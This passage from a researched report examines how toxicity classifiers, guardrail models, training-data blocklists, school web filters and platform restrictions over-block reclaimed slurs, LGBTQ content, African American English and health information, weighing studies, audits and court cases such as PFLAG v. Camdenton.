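*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) compared Perspective's scores with the judgments of people from the targeted groups. It used 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (an insult to women). Twenty-one annotators, each from a group that had reclaimed the word in question, said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author was an outsider. The table shows the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the share who answered yes and Perspective's score for attacks on identity.

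| | If the author is a group member | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what the annotators wanted for outsiders than to what they wanted for Black authors. Every such post scored at least 0.40. The exact sizes of the differences are doubtful because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, the scores are not real probabilities. But the underlying problem would remain on any scale, because Perspective scores only the text, whoever wrote it, while the annotators' answers changed with the author.

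Some of the errors could be recognized without knowing anything about the author. One post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once used the British slang word for them. Perspective's score for the post was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who wanted it reported.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then tested possible successors on the same 300 posts, with Perspective as a baseline. They ran four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model they call WildChat). They counted a use as reclaimed or derogatory if most annotators labeled it that way when assuming the author was a group member.

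WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all the derogatory ones, so its results on these posts were almost the same as a blocklist of the three words would produce. Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, though, and these were social media posts. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. It almost always labeled them "hate", although its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people, and a friendly use of a reclaimed word does neither.

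None of the systems agreed reliably with the annotators. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three words, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to their instructions. The same definitions made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse.

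ShieldGemma improved most. The researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. On average, this lowered its estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.13. The new policy worked a lot like a higher threshold, because it allowed more reclaimed speech but also made it easier for real abuse to get through.

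These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well do better, as Gemini 3.5 did in the moderation test described earlier. But a small platform may choose a moderation model because it is free and easy to run, and the results suggest that this is risky. The systems varied so much that what happened to a post could depend more on which one a platform had installed than on the platform's written rules.

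### When the annotators disagree

All of these tests compare a classifier with human judgment, and people disagree about slurs. That disagreement may be legitimate, in which case some of the classifiers' apparent errors are labels that reasonable people would also choose.

Toxicity labels depend partly on which group the raters belong to. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity? (2022)* compared LGBTQ raters with a control pool. In the control pool, 80% of raters called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. Every LGBTQ rater, but no control rater, objected to a remark hoping that a cat parasite would drive women to suicide. These two examples don't show how common such splits are, but classifiers trained separately on each pool's labels would learn different things from these comments.

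Members of the affected group often disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers usually want about 0.80. When annotators judged whether to report a group member's post, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for each of the three words, and it did not exceed 0.33 on any question. Only 11% to 13% of posts had unanimous agreement on whether the word was reclaimed. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word and thought it belonged more to cisgender gay men.

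The wording of the question also matters. When asked to assume nothing about the author, annotators called the slurs derogatory 58.5% of the time. About 59% of the same posts count as reclaimed in Chance and Chang's test, where annotators assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A filter that flagged one of these posts could be wrong by one standard but not the other.

Low agreement among the annotators weakens some of the conclusions about the newer models. Their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. Alpha and kappa are not strictly comparable, but the models seem to have agreed with the majority about as little as the annotators agreed among themselves. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems do worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. That could be true, and it would fit other studies'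 findings on African American English. But the annotators' labels were also least consistent for the n-word, and even an excellent model would score poorly against inconsistent labels.

The objection hardly affects Dixon and colleagues' results, because readers wouldn't plausibly disagree about whether "I am a gay man" is toxic. It doesn't account for WildGuard's results either. People can reasonably disagree about which of the 300 posts to remove, but WildGuard flags practically all of them, so it isn't separating posts to remove from posts to keep by anyone's standard. The case that classifiers penalize harmless speech is therefore stronger for plain mentions of a group than for slurs.

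Telling the model who wrote a post might help it handle reclaimed words, and Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept that information. Chance and colleagues oppose having software guess it, because that would mean building a system to sort users by race and sexuality. One of their interviewees said "I don't know what a better world would be like," since removing a post might spare one person harm but hurt the people who use the word among themselves.

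This evidence covers only the first two links in the chain from a ban to a harm. The texts are mostly tweets, comments and invented sentences, few of which ask for help. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees reported losing a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" appeared in their bio. If the interviewee was right about the reason, this is a real harm further along the chain, but no classifier test would have detected it.

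## Audits of filters run over web text

When developers publish both the filter they used to clean their training data and the text they ran it on, researchers can look at what the filter removed.

### How a page is lost over one word

Training data often comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. Google built C4, the collection used to train its T5 model, from the April 2019 snapshot. The company deleted pages with fewer than five sentences and pages of placeholder text, among others. It also deleted every page containing any word on a blocklist called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

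The list's creators wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting such words while people typed. A broad list does little harm there, because users can still type a blocked word. C4's filter, however, deletes a whole page over a single match. The list includes "sex", so the filter would delete a long article about antidepressants that mentioned their effect on people's sex lives even once.

The blocklist is especially likely to remove long pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and the words fall at random, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a 2,000-word page has an 18% chance. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first large audit of C4 and was published with versions of the collection from before and after blocklist filtering. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but 21% of the text.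 Consistent with this pattern, the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, so a detailed guide to a subject is more likely to be removed than a short note about it.

The blocklist also affected T5's vocabulary, which Google built from the cleaned text. The vocabulary has no entry for "sex", so T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### What the C4 blocklist removed

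Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care, so the filter clearly removed a lot besides the obscenity it was aimed at. Some clusters consisted of hate speech, so the other 69% of pages were not all harmless.

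The audit then looked for 22 identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "female". It ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which here compares how often a term and a removal occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Terms for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", were the most likely to be filtered, ahead of racial and ethnic terms.

Many of those pages were the kind the filter was meant to remove. When the researchers read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", only 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or nonsexual. Pornography sites use both words as labels, which probably explains part of the ranking. The researchers can't calculate a false positive rate from this sample, because they would also need to know how many harmless pages about lesbians the filter kept.

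The gaps between dialects look larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to guess each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English.

The model's guesses were poor, however. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the model's confidence was lowest, but in only 23% of those where it was highest. Many of the pages without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% is therefore partly a removal rate for spam. But the blocklist probably did make the dialect itself less common, because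 all the grammatical features that Deas and colleagues tracked, such as "He be driving", were less frequent after filtering.

### Filters that look for quality

Developers use other tools besides blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters on samples from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people named in each sample. The table shows the share of mentions that five of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term, and it includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

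| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

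The first three filters, which look for harmful text, all removed more mentions of women than of men, partly because of pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the top five for Western women before filtering. The C4 blocklist removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, so it doesn't disproportionately affect every disadvantaged group.

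The last two filters keep text that resembles examples of good writing. They removed far more text than the others, and more mentions of men. They were also bad at removing harmful text. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. An audit of toxicity filters alone can therefore miss most of the removals.

Quality filters can disadvantage particular groups too. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics.

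A similar problem affects collections of images. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited DataComp, a public collection of images with captions. DataComp's makers used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image, and kept the top 30%. Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity terms, even though the filter was not meant to judge offensiveness.

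Hong and colleagues don't claim that the words themselves caused this. Caption quality varies between websites, and pornography could again be part of the explanation. In a sample of about 400,000 captions, 211 were sexually explicit, and only 11 of those (5%) passed the CLIP filter. If explicit captions use "lesbian" more often than other captions do, captions containing the word will have a low pass rate even if the filter isn't biased against the word in ordinary captions.

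The same audit found that filtering can widen existing gaps, an effect Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. In about 11,000 images that each showed one face, according to Amazon's face-analysis software, faces labeled male outnumbered faces labeled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after. The researchers also estimated that an earlier filter for explicit material had let millions of explicit captions into the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs.

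### The June 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filters that clean training data with guardrail models. They argue that the filters can remove mentions of marginalized groups from the training data, and that guardrails can then remove them from the conversation.

The audit used sentences from about 103,000 English pages in Common Crawl. Each sentence mentioned a gender identity or a place of origin, or named a person whose gender or birthplace could be looked up. The audit tested four filters and three guardrail models on these sentences. The filters were the C4 blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. The guardrail models were Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research.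 The table gives the share of sentences that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
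| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The C4 blocklist and all three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Dolma's classifier, however, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing, so the paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that all the systems over-flag marginalized groups.

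Unlike the C4 blocklist, Hatebase flagged transgender mentions at a significantly lower rate. The researchers attribute this to a lack of slurs aimed at transgender people in its list. A filter with that gap could let abuse of transgender people through. Hatebase also flags some text that has nothing to do with slurs. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, one of its five most common matches was "married to".

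The guardrail models' decisions overlapped with those of the C4 blocklist. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for LlamaGuard 3. Their agreement with the other filters was weak. The guardrail models may react to sexual words much as a blocklist does. However, even a model that correctly judged every sentence by its meaning would agree with the blocklist to some extent, because sexual content tends to contain sexual words.

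### Why these are not rates for the web

Stranisci and colleagues report calculating the identity rates on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Ordinary sentences trigger these systems much less. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples from the same Common Crawl snapshot, the C4 blocklist removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions, rather than half. In the 2026 audit, each guardrail model classified as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged.

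Looking only at flagged sentences can also show a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose the web contains 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a list of sexual words flags 40 from each. A list of slurs flags 40 other sentences about the first group and 10 about the second. The sexual-word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group (40 of 80) and 80% of those about the second (40 of 50), even though it flagged 4% of all the sentences about each group.

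This may explain part of the transgender result, since Hatebase and Dolma's classifier both flagged transgender mentions less often. It could also raise the guardrail models' rates, because they tend to agree with the C4 blocklist. The finding about women is better supported. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, which were not limited to flagged sentences, the C4 blocklist removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men, a larger gap than the ratio of 1.3 in the 2026 audit.

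The 2026 figures also don't quite fit their description. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. The rates may therefore include some unflagged sentences, which makes it hard to say what population they describe.

The most extreme result concerns Central Americans. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3% and Qwen3Guard 98.7%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences about Central Americans, only the total of 9,975 for all 17 world regions. There must have been at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, and one flagged sentence in a smaller set would round to a higher percentage.

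Four hundred sentences would be enough if they came from 400 different pages, but the paper doesn't report the number of pages either. One pornography site that listed performers by nationality could supply hundreds of nearly identical sentences, which would produce rates this close to 100%. The confidence intervals wouldn't show this problem because they were calculated as if every sentence were independent. Until someone counts the pages, this result is weak evidence that the systems treat Central Americans differently.

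### Would people have kept the text?

Two linguistics students on an internship read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged. One sentence they kept, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, described how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. One student worried about losing health information.

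These percentages describe the sample, not the systems' overall error rates. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrail models disagreed, which are likely to be borderline cases. For example, if people would keep 95% of the disputed sentences and 50% of the undisputed ones, a sample that was 90% disputed would give a figure of about 90%. If only 40% of all flagged sentences were disputed, the true figure would be 68%.

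The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from the one the guardrail models were trained to answer. The students' decisions agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46. They sometimes treated similar sentences differently. They judged an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" worth keeping because it made sex workers visible, but judged another sentence advertising sexual services to be objectification. Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass and acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of views on harm.

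The guardrail results also don't show how often a transgender user's questions would be blocked. The researchers gave the models sentences from web pages as if users had typed them, but few people write to a chatbot for help in the style of an escort advertisement or a film review.

### What missing text does to a model

Removing text about a group could make a model worse at discussing that group. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested this most directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained one model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the pages that had high Perspective scores. The strictest version kept 22% of the pages.

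They then measured each model's loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of a text. Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text they tested, but by different amounts. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors roughly equally well, while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. The loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Some of this could come from training on less text, since a model has few examples of rare subjects to begin with.

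Filtering also made the models' output less toxic, as intended. With the strictest filter, human raters' average toxicity score for the models' continuations of tweets fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in white-aligned English.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they used several methods to make an already trained model, GPT-2, less toxic without changing its original training data. One method steers the model, as it writes, away from text that a classifier rates as toxic. This method multiplied the model's perplexity, another measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The likely cause, as described earlier, is that classifiers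 learn to treat identity words as signs of abuse.

These models are tiny by current standards, but some of the filters are still in use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, used Dolma's toxicity classifiers. Toxicity filters may not be the main problem for newer models, though. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested how well a model trained on Dolma's data predicted queer slang. The model's performance on a term did not correlate significantly with the toxicity scores of sentences containing it, but the model did better on terms whose sentences had higher quality scores. The quality filter may have removed text like the lower-scoring sentences from the training data, or polished sentences may be easier to predict.

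These studies provide little evidence about the quality of the answers users get. A model that predicts queer slang badly may still give good advice on coming out, because pages that pass the filter also cover the topic and developers train models further before releasing them. Removing text could even improve the answers. If most of the pages that mention lesbians in some part of the web are pornographic, a model trained on all of them might be more likely to treat a lesbian's question as sexual.

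A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on data filtered with a blocklist and one on the same data unfiltered, and compare their answers to questions that the affected groups actually ask. This is feasible on a small scale, since each of Welbl and colleagues' models took about five days to train on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on the most widely used models. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how their developers filtered harmful text, and most developers had not released their filter code.

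## Filters and word bans observed in use

Researchers who test a classifier or audit a web archive choose the texts themselves, but outsiders mostly learn what a live service's filter blocks from people who run into a block and complain. Such cases are weak evidence of how often filters block text, though they show how operators explain a block and what it takes to get it lifted.

### YouTube's Restricted Mode

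YouTube introduced Restricted Mode in 2010 for schools and other institutions, and for people who wanted more control over what they saw. In *Restricted Mode*, a March 2017 company blog post, Johanna Wright explained that YouTube had designed the mode to hide mature topics broadly, such as profanity, violence and "discussion of certain diseases like addictions and eating disorders". About 1.5% of YouTube's daily views came from people with the mode on. The mode is optional, but a school or library can turn it on for everyone who uses its computers.

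In mid-March 2017, creators of LGBTQ videos checked their own channels with YouTube's Restricted Mode turned on. According to PinkNews' *YouTube defends decision to hide LGBT videos after move outrages users* (2017), Fiona Morris found that 67 of her 136 videos had disappeared, including her coming-out story. The mode also hid videos on gender from Queer Kid Stuff, an LGBTQ channel for children. The Fader's *YouTube Has Issued A Statement Following Complaints Over Hidden LGBTQ Videos* (2017) reported that Tyler Oakley, who had more than 8 million subscribers, could not see his own video "8 Black LGBTQ+ Trailblazers Who Inspire Me".

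YouTube at first defended Restricted Mode. IBTimes UK's *YouTube responds after 'insidious' Restricted Mode hides LGBTQ+ videos* quotes a statement that LGBTQ videos were available in the mode, "but videos that discuss more sensitive issues may not be." The statement didn't explain why a list of trailblazers would count as sensitive. Wright then apologized in a post, conceding that the feature "isn't working the way it should" and that the system sometimes misjudged context. Wright named four videos that YouTube had wrongly hidden, including "Coming Out To Grandma" and a music video by the duo Tegan and Sara.

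In April, YouTube's *An update on Restricted Mode* announced that engineers had fixed a fault in the filter. The fix made 12 million more videos available in the mode, including "hundreds of thousands" with LGBTQ content. YouTube also opened a form for reporting wrongly hidden videos. (Some LGBTQ creators later sued the company anyway.)

"Hundreds of thousands" out of 12 million is between 2% and 8%, so most of the restored videos had no LGBTQ content. The fault may still have affected LGBTQ videos disproportionately, but YouTube didn't publish their share of all videos on the site. If it was 1%, they were two to eight times as common among the restored videos as on the site, and if it was 8%, they were not overrepresented. Morris's count also lacks a comparison, because nobody counted how many of a straight vlogger's videos about dating the mode would have hidden.

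The April post added that the mode should not filter out people's content because of attributes like gender identity, race, religion or sexual orientation. That rules out treating people differently because of who they are, but restricting certain subjects can still affect some groups more than others. Videos that discuss drug use or abuse would probably remain hidden, as would overly detailed conversations about sex. Videos that give specific details of wars, terrorism or crimes in which people died might also stay hidden, even without graphic images. The rule on drugs covers someone explaining how they quit heroin, and the rule on violent events covers a refugee describing the bombing of their town. The new form would be of little use to either, because YouTube meant to hide such videos.

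### Health pages and school filters

The best measurement of how filters treat health information is more than twenty years old. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, was a study for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organization. The researchers imitated teenagers' searches, running 24 about health and 6 for pornography, then sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and about 1,000 others.

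 They then tested seven filtering products on these sites, six of them common in schools and libraries, at two or three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

For every 100 health sites and 100 pornographic sites that students try to open, moving a filter from its least restrictive setting to the moderate one blocks three more pornographic sites and about four more health sites. Moving to the next setting blocks one more pornographic site and 19 more health sites. A district that is held responsible only for the pornography it lets through still has a reason to choose the stricter setting. Only one of 20 school and library systems surveyed used the least restrictive setting, according to InternetNews' *Study*.

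Blocking rates also varied by subject, which the averages don't show. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some searches related to sexuality, such as "condoms" and "gay", seven times the overall rate. The Advocate's *Study* (2002) reported that at the most restrictive setting, the filters blocked about half of all sexual health sites. Gay, lesbian and queer teenagers look up sexual health information more often than their classmates, so they would also run into these blocks more often.

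Supporters of filters could cite the same study. *See No Evil* (2002), KFF's own summary, concluded that filters can block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, as long as schools avoid the most restrictive settings. Victoria Rideout, who co-wrote the study, said in Government Technology that "a little filtering is probably OK". The table's first row supports this, though hardly any of the surveyed systems used the setting in that row.

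The products have changed since 2002, and no teenagers took part, so the percentages don't describe today's filters. But Richardson and colleagues knew how many harmless sites they had tested, which almost nobody who has studied filters in use since then has known.

### The Camdenton case

The Supreme Court upheld CIPA's filtering requirement for libraries in 2003. According to The Markup, the Court reasoned that filters did not unduly limit people's rights as long as anyone 17 or older could ask for a site to be unblocked. Such a safeguard can fail, as the lawsuit over the Camdenton school district's filter showed. That lawsuit led to the 2012 order against viewpoint discrimination.

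The Camdenton R-III School District used URL Blacklist, a free set of address lists sorted by subject, and blocked the sites on its "sexuality" list. *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (US District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2012) traces that list to DMOZ, a web directory compiled by volunteers. DMOZ had one section on sexuality and another on gay, lesbian and bisexual subjects, including history, law and religion. The "sexuality" list contained over 99% of the sites in both sections. Sites hostile to LGBT people were generally on the "religion" list, which Camdenton did not block, but the site of Evangelicals Concerned, a religious group with a supportive view, was on the "sexuality" list.

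The filter's slant came from how an outside list, URL Blacklist, had sorted the web. The list's creator worked under the pseudonym "Dr. Guardian" from a small house in the British countryside.

The list was also bad at blocking pornography. In a test on 500 sexually explicit sites, it missed 30%, while a competing product, CIPAFilter, missed 3.2%. CIPAFilter's developer ran the test and had an obvious interest in the result, but the court accepted it. The plaintiffs also found 41 supportive LGBT sites that URL Blacklist blocked, and none of the five school filters they tested blocked any of them. On the questions from *Griggs*, the list served its purpose badly, and the district could have bought a filter that worked better and excluded less.

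In its defense, the Camdenton district said students could ask it to unblock a site. Over five or six years it had received about 2,000 requests and granted about 80% of them, usually within a day. But the student who sued as Jane Doe feared that a request would "draw attention" to her and lead to more taunting. The form asked for a username and gave "jdoe for John Doe" as an example. The court found that students would reasonably doubt their anonymity, and that having to ask carried a stigma even if nobody could identify them.

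The court distinguished between excluding a viewpoint and excluding a subject. If Camdenton had excluded everything about LGBT issues, friendly or hostile, the court would have applied a more lenient standard, which requires only that the decision be reasonable. A consistent topic-level ban may be easier to defend in court than a ban on one viewpoint, although it would keep the same supportive sites from the same students. The order was preliminary, and its findings would not have bound the court at a trial. The case ended without one, in a consent judgment that April, listed on the ACLU's *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* page.

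### What 16 districts blocked

For a 2024 investigation, The Markup asked 26 school districts for about a month of filter records. Sixteen provided some, which listed over 1.9 billion blocks. *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) explains that the records don't show whether a student, a teacher or a visitor was blocked. The total also includes blocked ads and images on pages that otherwise loaded, so it is a poor measure of how often students failed to reach something they wanted.

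Thirteen districts reported the categories of content their filters blocked. Games and social media were among the most blocked, and pornography was not in any district's top ten. Critics can take this to mean that filters mostly block material other than what the law requires them to block. It doesn't prove that pornography filters are unnecessary, since students who expect a block may not try to visit those sites.

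Of the 13 districts, only Rockwood blocked a category specific to LGBTQ sites. Its records listed almost 50 sites under "human sexuality", none of which hosted pornographic images. Seattle's filter had a similar category, but the district did not block it. Eight districts blocked sites labeled "sex education" or "abortion".

These figures suggest that outright LGBTQ categories are rarer than the well-known cases imply, but the sample doesn't represent the country well. The Markup began with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, which probably made strict filters more common in the sample. On the other hand, ten districts released nothing, including Katy, whose filter had blocked The Trevor Project.

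The Rockwood school district, 150 miles from Camdenton, had the same asymmetry in its web filter. It blocked It Gets Better, a group that supports LGBTQ youth, for younger students, but allowed Focus on the Family, a Christian group that publishes anti-LGBTQ material. The district's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, had not heard of the Camdenton case. A court order against one district evidently does little to inform others, and the country has more than 13,000 districts.

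Newer evidence concerns schoolwork in general. CalMatters (2025) reported that about 70% of both teachers and students said filters get in the way of assignments. In an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, 57% of teachers said so, with 62% in schools with high poverty rates and 50% in others. The gap may exist because students in poorer schools have stricter filters or are less able to switch to another device, but the survey figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

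### Instagram's hidden search terms

Social media companies have been adding their own restrictions for minors. In 2024 Meta began hiding more "sensitive content" from teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, and that September it moved teenagers on Instagram to special accounts. Metro Weekly attributes the restrictions to demands from lawmakers and parents who feared minors would see sexually explicit material.

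In January 2025, User Mag reported in *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* that Instagram's sensitive content setting had hidden posts under dozens of LGBTQ hashtags, including #gay, #lesbian, #bisexual, #trans and #nonbinary. The setting affected anyone who had it on, and it was on by default for teenagers. A teenager who searched for one of these terms got a blank page and a prompt to read about Instagram's restrictions on sensitive content.

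Meta lifted the block after User Mag asked about it. A spokesperson said that the company had "mistakenly restricted" the terms and did not consider LGBTQ terms sensitive under its policies. Meta did not say what had gone wrong. Pornographers use some of the same hashtags, so a classifier or a person compiling a list could have mistaken the terms for pornographic ones, much as the C4 blocklist removed harmless pages along with pornographic ones. Later that month, Instagram also hid results for #democrats and #republicans behind a sensitive-content notice (Karpus, 2025, *Instagram blocks search for political hashtags almost immediately after Trump's inauguration*). Meta called that an error too. The second incident makes it a little more believable that the company's systems could hide a word that nobody had decided to ban.

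User Mag also reports that posts about heterosexual couples flourished under the same setting. This is a reporter's observation, and a count of comparable posts would be much stronger evidence. But anyone could check the search block itself by searching for #gay.

The mistake lasted for months even though it affected some of the most obvious words on the subject. Some teenagers and creators posted warnings, but these got little attention. Several LGBTQ teenagers told User Mag that they had trouble finding others like themselves on Instagram but hadn't known about the restrictions. GLAAD, an LGBTQ media advocacy group, said that Meta should test significant changes before releasing them. Searching for a few dozen identity terms from a teenager's account would have revealed the problem in minutes.

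Meta has since widened the restrictions. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Adds Tighter ‘PG-13’ Content Restrictions for Teens* reported that Instagram would use AI to judge whether posts would be acceptable in a PG-13 film. The new settings also hide strong language, some risky stunts and marijuana paraphernalia.

### A ban on one word

Meta deliberately restricted the use of "shaheed", an Arabic honorific usually translated as "martyr". The company keeps a list of dangerous organizations and individuals, such as terrorists, and forbids users to praise them. Meta reasoned that calling someone a martyr is praise, so it removed any post it found that used "shaheed" for a person on the list. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), it did not remove posts for using the word by itself or to refer to anyone else.

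That is narrower than a ban on every use of the word, but Meta told the Oversight Board, which the company set up and funds to review its moderation, that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta did not apply its usual exceptions for reporting on listed people, discussing them neutrally or condemning them.

Meta's rule always treated "shaheed" as equivalent to the English "martyr". In its March 2024 opinion, the Oversight Board explained that this was a problem because people also use the word for someone who dies in an accident, in a natural disaster or as a bystander to political violence. In some Muslim communities it is also a given name or a surname. Even when the word refers to a listed person, a speaker can use it in a news report or an academic discussion without endorsing anything that person did.

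The burden fell mostly on speakers of Arabic and of other languages that have borrowed the word, many of whom are Muslim. In the burden formula, *t* is close to zero for someone who writes only in English and much higher for someone who reports in Arabic on a conflict involving a listed group. The rule mentioned no religion or nationality. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not meant as praise, "particularly among Arabic speakers".

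Meta had started to reconsider the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board was finishing its recommendations when Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. It paused to check whether they still held in such a crisis, and decided that they did.

The Board advised Meta to remove "shaheed" for a listed person only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

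- an image of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or advocacy of doing so
- a reference to an event that Meta had listed, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, the exceptions for news, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply.

Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to arson or looting. Before it dropped three of them, its staff labeled real posts from the markets where the word was most common to see what the narrower rule would allow. In July 2024, Meta announced that the remaining three signals caught the most potentially harmful content and that it would adopt the recommendation in full.

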